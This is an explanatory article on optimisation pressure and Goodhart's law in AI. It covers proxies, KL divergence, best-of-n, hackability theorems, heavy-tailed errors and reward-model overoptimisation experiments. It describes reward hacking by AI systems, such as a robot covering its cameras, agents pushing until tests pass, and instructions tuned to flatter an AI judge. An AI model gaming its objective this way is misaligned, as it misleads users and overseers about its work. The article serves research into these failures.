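# How strongly deployed AI systems should optimise their stated objectives

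## What does it mean to optimise an objective more strongly?

In artificial intelligence, to optimise is to search for the behaviour that makes some number as large as possible. Most AI systems in use are products of such a search, and many continue searching after release. The number is usually a substitute for what people want from the system. A company that runs a chatbot wants helpful and truthful answers, which no computer can measure directly, so it trains the chatbot to raise a score that another model assigns. An engineer who gives a bug to a coding agent (a model that writes and runs code on its own) wants software that works, and tells the agent to make the tests pass. Researchers and developers disagree about how hard a deployed system should pursue such a substitute, and whether it should raise the number as far as it can or be held back because the number doesn't fully match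 what people want.

### Objectives, goals and proxies

The stated objective is what developers or users train, select or instruct a system to achieve. The intended goal is what they want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, used as the stated objective.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe where the proxies for language models come from. In one common arrangement, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those people's preferences, reducing judgements about tone, truth and usefulness to a single score. Some developers replace the people with an AI judge, and the score then misses whatever the judge misses. For mathematics and code, they can use a verifier, a program that checks whether an output is correct, though one that looks only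 at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation. After release, the user's prompt also serves as a proxy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats it as a lossy copy of what the user has in mind, which includes unstated assumptions and alternatives the user rejected without recording why.

Misspecification is any difference between the stated objective and the intended goal. Some differences do no harm. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the example of a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top-ranked answer still gives the best one. Wang and colleagues use "misspecification" only for proxies that get the order wrong.

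Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the intended goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a standard example from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its cameras. A system can exploit a flaw in its objective without understanding it. A procedure that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will select a faulty output if one of the candidates scores highest by exploiting the flaw.

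The general observation is older and comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists one of his papers for that conference as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" and reports that the breakdowns were worst for the measures that banks had picked as targets. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from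 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). It omits the hedge "tend to" and the word "pressure", which are useful because a measure can survive a little pressure and fail under more. A measure can also fail by several different mechanisms.

### Where the pressure comes from

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process pushes the stated objective up. A deployed system can come under it in four places.

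During training, each step adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with high proxy scores become more likely. More steps generally mean more pressure. Developers often penalise the model for drifting from the reference policy, which is the system's behaviour before optimisation began. Weakening that penalty also raises the pressure.

A system can optimise an objective more strongly by selecting among candidate outputs, without any change to the model's weights. In the simplest form, best-of-n, the system generates n candidates and shows the user only the one with the highest proxy score. Raising n from 4 to 100 requires changing only one setting, but it makes the pool far more likely to contain an output whose proxy score is much too high.

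An agent applies optimisation pressure by trying repeatedly. A coding agent, for example, tries a fix, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, perhaps for hours, until the tests pass. A long session is therefore somewhat like best-of-n with a large n, except that the agent can use what it learned from each attempt to guide the next. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) ties pressure to how aggressively a system searches against its evaluator, so two systems with identical evaluators can be under very different amounts of pressure.

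Repeated retraining on product metrics is slower and harder to see. A company ships a version, measures clicks or ratings, keeps whatever raised them and builds the next version from there. Small changes in each round can accumulate. Wahi reports a case from a production system in which a standing set of instructions to the model was revised, and the score came from an AI judge rather than from users. One revision adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at its actual job, identifying defects, did not change. The case therefore shows a score rising without better performance at the task, but it does not show a decline in quality. Because instructions of this kind persist, a shortcut that gets into them affects how the model handles every later input.

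### Measuring it

Training steps, candidates and hours are different units. To compare at least some of them, researchers measure how far the system's behaviour has moved from the reference policy. The usual measure is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). If π₀(y) is the probability that the reference policy produces output y, and π(y) is the probability after optimisation, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

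The KL divergence is the average, over the outputs the system now produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* covers the special case where the process keeps drawing outputs until one lands in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's original probability, so accepting only outputs from the top 1% gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

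Best-of-n has a formula of its own. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which crowds towards 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u works out at −1/n, and so

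KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

That gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.62 at n = 100. Growth is so slow that reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, according to OpenAI, so developers who want to optimise more strongly usually turn to training.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many times the system draws, it can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long texts, where any particular output is very improbable, the formula is close to exact as long as n is not too large.

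KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved, which is a poor guide to how much damage the move does. Wahi illustrates this with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the proxy mistakenly rewards. A shift of 0.280 nats that cuts the overrated output's probability from 33% to 15% brings the proxy closer to the truth, while a shift of only 0.013 nats that raises it to 40% makes the proxy less accurate. A small divergence does limit the possible damage. If the proxy's errors span a range of width M, a shift of d nats can change the average overrating by at most M·√(d/2). For the smaller shift, that limit is about 0.08, and the actual increase is about 0.07.

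The other forms of pressure are harder to measure on this scale. For example, limiting how many lines of instructions may change in each revision does not limit the divergence, because changing one line can alter a system's behaviour much more than changing a page.

### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model can give three answers to a prompt. The good answer has a true quality of 0.9 and the mediocre one 0.6, and the model gives each 49% of the time. The other 2% of the time, it gives a rare answer with a true quality of 0.4.

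The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious surface feature that raters happened to reward. The rare answer scores 1.0 on this feature, while the other two score 0.2 and 0.3. As a result, the rare answer gets the highest proxy score even though it is the worst of the three, with 0.64 against 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for the mediocre one.

On ordinary outputs nobody would notice. Across the model's normal behaviour the correlation between proxy and true quality is about 0.88. Under best-of-n the following happens:

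| Candidates drawn (n) | Good answer returned | Mediocre answer returned | Rare answer returned | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 72% | under 0.01% | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 13% | practically 0% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 | 3.10 |

True quality rises and then falls because selection does two things at different speeds. The mediocre answer survives only if every one of the n draws is mediocre, which has probability 0.49ⁿ and roughly halves with each extra draw. The rare answer wins whenever it appears at all, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ and at first grows by about two percentage points per draw. Together they give an average true quality of

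0.4 + 0.5·(0.98ⁿ) − 0.3·(0.49ⁿ).

Average quality peaks at n = 4. By then selection has removed most of the mediocre answers, and further draws mainly raise the chance of drawing the rare answer. From n = 19 onwards, average quality is lower than it would be with no selection. As n grows further, the system returns the rare answer almost every time and average quality approaches 0.4. The average proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who tracked only that score would see steady improvement.

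Overoptimisation is the range in which raising the proxy score further worsens results on the intended goal, and here it starts just past n = 4. At n = 16 the system is overoptimised but still slightly better than the reference policy. Some researchers reserve the term "reward hacking" for results worse than the reference policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if fully optimising it yields less true reward than the reference policy does. Gans's proxy meets this definition, since fully optimising it scores 0.4 on the intended goal, well below the reference policy's 0.743.

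Training produces a curve of the same shape. Gans writes the standard training problem as maximising the average proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model, so a smaller λ means more optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales. With these three answers, as λ decreases, average true quality rises to about 0.86 near λ = 0.035, drops below its starting value once λ is under about 0.008, and falls towards 0.4 as λ approaches zero. The peak is a little higher than under best-of-n, which responds only to the order of the scores, because training responds to the size of the differences and the rare answer's lead is tiny.

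Nobody in this example reacts to being measured, so selection alone causes the damage. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a different setting, in which people who face a prediction model alter their own data at some cost.

Gans chose the numbers to make a point, and the location of the peak depends on them. If the rare answer came up once in 10,000 draws instead of once in 50, with the other two sharing the rest equally, best-of-100 would give an average quality of about 0.895 and look excellent. No value of n is therefore safe in general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the rise and fall in language models, so the pattern is not just an artefact of the toy example.

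### Two positions

A developer could fix the system in the example either by correcting the scorer or by leaving it unchanged and stopping at four draws. If the corrected scorer gave the rare answer 0.61 instead of 0.64, the good answer would rank first, and quality would rise towards 0.9 with more draws.

Some people hold that developers should fix the objective and that, once it is good enough, the system should pursue it at full strength, since anything less sacrifices performance. Others hold that a real objective will always contain errors nobody has found yet, and that the optimiser needs its own limit because strong optimisation is very good at finding them. Standard training from human feedback already combines the two approaches, since developers try to improve the reward model and use a KL penalty to restrain the optimiser in the meantime.

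## When is stronger optimisation harmless, and when does it do damage?

Whether a system needs a limit on optimisation depends first on what is wrong with its objective. Some flawed proxies stay harmless under almost any amount of optimisation, while others become harmful after only a little. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a proxy can diverge from the goal.

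### Four ways a proxy can fail

In regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the option with the highest score partly selects for favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The recruits will probably play better than people picked at random, but not as well as their height suggests. Every imperfect proxy has this flaw, but it is mild because the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value.

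Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches outcomes so unusual that the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so a damage forecast based on ordinary readings goes wrong in a hurricane. Gans's example was also an extremal failure, because the proxy tracked quality well across ordinary outputs but failed on a rare one. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

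Causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Gao and colleagues suggest a case in which informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may learn from this to favour length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial failure, someone with other aims manipulates the proxy. In the usual example, which may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

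Most of the mathematics covers the regressional and extremal types. It assumes a fixed relationship between proxy and goal, but causal and adversarial failures change that relationship during optimisation.

### Leaving something out

One common way to get an objective wrong is to omit part of what people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a world where utility rises with each of several valued attributes. A robot maximises an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, raising one attribute means lowering another.

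Their example is a feed that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and costlier, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers make the objective the sum of only revenue and engagement quality.

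Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below zero. The budget is fully used (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100) and utility is 16. As the robot shifts resources equally towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The objective is then 10 and can still go higher, so the robot continues. It finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being at zero, and utility at 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

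Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete objective of this type drives the omitted attributes to their minimum if the robot settles in a final state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes, and score higher.

That isn't always a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the robot is certain to push utility below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, which the floor of zero prevented in the feed. Moving the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either infeasible or very bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.) Diminishing returns are enough to meet this second condition,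 provided that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never approach zero. Diminishing returns here means that the utility gained from spending more resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Under these conditions, the loss occurs whichever optimisation method the robot uses.

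They also prove that some remedies work. For example, if the robot holds fixed every attribute that its objective omits, any gain on a suitably written objective is a gain in utility. They concede that this is hard in practice, because the developer would have to protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

Another remedy is to let a human revise the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because between two check-ins the robot might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a negligible gain. In the worst case, the best choice is to switch it off immediately. Revision works better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only to free resources that it then uses. An objective built from the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resources then guarantees improvement close to the present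 state. If the robot moves slowly relative to the check-ins and the human keeps updating the objective, the improvement continues until the most valuable attributes yield roughly equal utility per unit of resources. Combining revision with a freeze on everything unmentioned leads to the best attainable state, which in the feed is 5 for each attribute. Here, optimisation needs to be limited between check-ins but not over the long run.

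A commenter on the online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* called the main theorem unsurprising and possibly misleading, arguing that it rules out actions that are good on every count. The objection is partly right, because although the model allows such actions while spare resources remain, it leaves out inventions that make resources go further. The theorem therefore fits a mature product competing for a fixed amount of attention better than it fits a field like drug discovery.

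### Proxies that can never mislead

An incomplete objective isn't always dangerous. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which proxies are safe under any amount of optimisation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and a proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

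They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. Roughly, an owner can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single thing mentioned.

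This works because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Once policies can involve chance, almost no proxy qualifies. Take three policies with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a proxy that gives them 0, 0.4 and 1. The proxy ranks them in the correct order. Now add a policy that starts by choosing at random between the best policy, with 45% probability, and the worst. Its expected reward is 0.45 on both measures, so switching to it from the middle policy raises the proxy reward from 0.4 to 0.45 but lowers the true reward from 0.5 to 0.45.

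The coin toss can have any weight, so the only way to prevent this is for the middle policy to have exactly the same relative position on both reward scales. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. Over all policies that can randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and two non-constant linear functions that never disagree over a continuous range of policies must rank them identically. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, since they also form a continuous range.

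A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of distinct policies. A company choosing among five finished models is therefore in a better position than a training process that can shift probabilities in any direction.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". A proxy reward counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even if no realistic search would ever move from one policy to the other. The definition also covers policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which are usually no cause for worry. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Calling a proxy "hackable" therefore means that optimising it could do damage, whether or not that is likely. They advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled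 setting, and validating that policy before deploying it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a looser definition, under which a proxy fails only if optimising it fully does worse than the reference policy. In Gans's example of three answers, the corrected scorer gave the rare answer 0.61 and still ranked it above the mediocre one, so the proxy is hackable in the strict sense. But optimising it fully returns the good answer every time, so it passes the looser test.

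### Thin and heavy tails

Neither definition is enough to work out how strongly a developer can optimise a flawed proxy before doing damage. Several results from 2024 and 2025 address this question by looking at the size of the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They model optimisation as keeping only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold.

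The effect of stronger optimisation depends on the tail of each distribution, meaning how fast probabilities shrink as values become more extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if these probabilities shrink more slowly than any exponential curve. A normal distribution has a thin tail. A value more than 8 standard deviations above the mean is about 50 billion times rarer than one more than 4 above it.

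Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the goal and an independent error, each following a standard normal distribution. Because the two have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so an outcome with a score of x has an expected goal of x/2. The score is twice the expected goal, but a higher score always means a better expected outcome. Keeping the top 1% of outcomes by proxy score raises the average goal from 0 to 1.88. Keeping the top one in 10,000 raises it to 2.80, and the top one in a million to 3.50.

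Now replace the error with one whose probability density is 2/(π(1 + x²)²). It also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71, the same as before. Its tail is much heavier, however, and an error above 8 is less than eight times rarer than one above 4. The expected goal now behaves quite differently:

| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
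|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, moderate selection works slightly better than before, because most errors are smaller. The expected goal peaks at about 1.5 near a score of 3, then falls back towards zero, its value without selection. For a large score x, it is approximately 4/x.

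The reason is that the most likely way to reach a high score depends on the distribution of the error. For a score of 10 with normal errors, an even split of 5 from the goal and 5 from the error is about 70 billion times likelier than a goal of 0 and an error of 10, because two fairly unusual values are far more likely than one extreme value. With the heavy-tailed error, the goal of 0 and error of 10 is about 18,000 times likelier than the even split. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay by Kwa and Thomas that grew into the paper, puts the change-over at the exponential distribution. With thinner tails, selecting for a high score increases both components, and with heavier ones nearly all of the increase is in whichever component has the heavier tail.

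High scores are also much more common when errors are heavy-tailed, so comparing the columns row by row overstates the damage from a given amount of selection. The gap is still large when the amount of selection is equal. Among the highest-scoring one in 4,500 outcomes, the goal averages about 2.7 with normal errors and about 0.3 with heavy-tailed ones.

The general theorems follow the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the goal and the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, the expected goal grows without limit as optimisation gets stronger, provided the goal has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal returns to its starting value. They prove a related result for training, where a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Heavy tails in the goal help. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang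 gave both quantities power-law tails and made the goal's the heavier one, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top outcomes approached 1, because very high scores then come mostly from outcomes that are exceptional on the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) name these regimes in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. There is no Goodhart effect if the proxy stays correlated with the goal and the goal rises to its maximum. In the benign regime, the correlation fades among the selected outcomes but the goal keeps rising, as in the normal example. There, the correlation among outcomes scoring above m shrinks roughly as √2/m, to about 0.14 at m = 10, because the selected outcomes have similar scores and the small differences between them are weak evidence of quality. In the weak regime, the expected goal stays below a ceiling that is lower than its maximum, as with the heavy-tailed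 error. In the strong regime, it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" for any case where the correlation turns negative, which would include the falling part of the table.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, it can be counterproductive to keep less than the top 49%. With 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But the correlation alone doesn't determine where to stop, because these figures come from cases with a bounded goal and a thick-tailed error. In the normal example the correlation is only 0.71, and choosing one outcome in a million still helps. In another of their examples, where the goal also has a power-law tail, the correlation turns negative only when selection is as strict as about one in four million.

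### When the goal falls below its starting level

In all these cases, too much selection loses the earlier gain but doesn't push the average goal value below its starting level, because the error is independent of the goal. Keeping only outcomes that score at least t weights each goal value g by the chance that the error is at least t − g. This chance is never smaller for a higher g, so selection can't favour worse outcomes over better ones. The average can fall below its starting level only if the error depends on the goal and large overestimates are more likely where the goal value is low.

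In the feed example, the objective omits diversity and well-being, so the error is minus the sum of those two attributes. The error is largest when they have fallen furthest, so an optimiser that searches for large errors also searches for this damage.

With normal distributions, each extra point of proxy score changes the expected goal by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between the two. This change is negative when c is below −a. The proxy is then negatively correlated with the goal even before any optimisation, so an ordinary check on a sample of outputs would reveal the problem.

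Cases where the error depends on the goal only in the tail are more troubling. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal. Someone who checked the proxy separately on good, mediocre and terrible outcomes would find it unbiased and equally precise on all of them. The error differs only in having a slightly heavier tail where the goal is worse, yet under strong enough selection this makes the expected goal fall without limit.

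Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which the goal can't go below 0, averages 1, and tends to be low when the error is large. For one choice of their parameters, outcomes scoring above a high threshold m have an average goal of about 1/m², so those above 30 average roughly 0.001. This average falls faster as m rises when the error's tail is lighter, because an extreme error is then even stronger evidence of a very low goal. The usual rule that lighter tails are safer assumes that the error is independent of the goal.

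Even with thin-tailed errors, stronger optimisation is not guaranteed to keep improving the goal if the errors depend on it. In a counterexample from the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the goal is standard normal and the proxy is perfectly accurate except when the goal lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with variance 4. The highest scores come overwhelmingly from ordinary outcomes with large errors, because those are more common than extreme outcomes. However hard one selects, the expected goal can't end up above 1. If the same noise applied everywhere, the expected goal would grow without limit, so making the proxy more accurate on the best outcomes has made it a worse target.

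El-Mhamdi and Hoang's small simulation shows how such errors could arise after release. A recommender picks content for a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure used to choose among versions of the recommender underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the version ranked highest by the measure scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real products, but it does show how a system that changes its users can score well on a test that treats them as fixed.

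### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Applying the theorems on tails requires knowing the error's tail, the goal's tail and how the two depend on each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in real settings neither the goal nor the error is observable. People can estimate both by judging the true quality of a sample of outputs, but a modest sample will miss the outputs that make up the tail.

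The proxy is easy to observe. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and others written by a language model. The distributions mostly looked thin-tailed and close to normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores and found none extreme enough to matter for their theorem. A thin-tailed proxy suggests a thin-tailed error, because a heavy tail in the error would usually show up in the proxy.

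The inference could fail if goal and error both have heavy tails that cancel, although Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely. A model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical question is whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range the optimiser can reach, which widens as the optimiser gets stronger. The result applies only to those two reward models and isn't evidence about a test suite or a click count.

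Independence is the least plausible assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to be violated in practice, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang concede that, for the same reason, their independent-error theorems probably don't apply to deployed algorithms. A critic of the essay gave the example of an expert who scores written proposals. The expert's mistakes may be close to random noise on ordinary proposals, but a proposal written to manipulate the expert gets a high score because of what is wrong with it, so the error in its score is far from independent.

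The other theorems are no easier to apply. A developer who could list the omitted attributes would presumably have included the important ones. To confirm that a proxy is unhackable, they would need to know how the true reward ranks every policy.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal, developers can't tell whether the gap is harmless or will end in collapse, and so can't locate the breaking point in advance. From this they argue for a general limit on optimising very capable systems. Their premise is sound in theory, because two proxies with the same correlation, average error and variance can behave in opposite ways under stronger optimisation. But this doesn't show that the harmful case is the usual one, and developers can still increase optimisation in steps, measuring true quality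 at each step, for as long as people can judge the outputs.

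## What do experiments show when a proxy is pushed harder?

To find where stronger optimisation starts to make outputs worse, someone has to judge their true quality at many levels of optimisation. People are too slow and expensive to do that thousands of times. In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges, and later researchers have borrowed the design.

### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of many pairs, then trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They could check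 the gold score at every stage.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The average gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here *a* sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b·exp(a/b − 1). Under these formulas, a modest overshoot loses little of the gain. At twice the KL divergence of the peak, about 17% of the peak gain is lost under best-of-n and 8% under reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at 4 times the peak's divergence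 for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies did better. As the proxy grew, *b* shrank smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed, so the improvement came almost entirely from *b*, and the peak moved higher and further out. Gao and colleagues attribute *b* mainly to extremal failure, which would mean that larger proxies are more reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

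Gold scores also rose with more data once proxies were trained on more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons clearly helped, but four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula linking a and b to the amount of data.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to go past it, so a divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

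Wang and colleagues review later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues' curve also implies diminishing returns. If a and b stay constant, splitting the distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final score, so each extra round adds less. Wang and colleagues also describe scoring models that reason before giving a score. These beat simpler scorers on held-out comparisons, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once another model was trained against them.

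### How much optimisation the data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) supplied the missing formula for data. It showed that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence budget, meaning the KL divergence the optimised system may reach.

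Their proof uses a simplified world in which the true quality of every possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Two ceilings then apply, and the lower one binds:

- A system that starts out knowing nothing about quality and moves by at most K nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). This matches the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw before the peak.
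- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt at hand. The data give no information about any other response. The best of N draws from a normal distribution averages no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which leads to a ceiling of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The quantity p measures how well comparisons collected on some prompts carry over to others. When p is small, most of the data is useless for any particular prompt.

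This implies that the budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats, whatever the value of p. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to log n − 1, n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee depends on log(p√(2M)), because ranking m responses against each other takes about m²/2 comparisons, so ten times as much data supports a budget only 1.15 nats larger. The rule gives the rate at which the budget should grow but not where it should start, since p is an idealisation that a developer can't simply read off a dataset.

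The formula levels off at high K, whereas the 2022 curves fall. The proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected true quality given the data, so a response nobody compared gets an average score. Optimising such a proxy harder can't lower true quality on average. This isn't guaranteed for a trained reward model, which may give a very high score to a response unlike anything in its data.

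Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each proxy. They also tried reweighting the same responses by the exponential of their proxy scores, as an idealised stand-in for reinforcement learning.

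For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A fit in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted this proxy very slightly better than √(log M). For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square root when labels were free of noise. The experiment therefore shows that peak gain grows roughly logarithmically with data, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula.

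If gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the gain by √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.40. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add 22%. Doubling the gain reached at 300,000 comparisons would take about 8 × 10²¹. These figures assume that p is 1 and that there is no constant term. If p were 0.01, the first 500-fold increase would roughly double the gain. With either value of p, a 500-fold increase would add 6.2 nats to the budget, so extra data increases the room for optimisation much more than it increases the gain.

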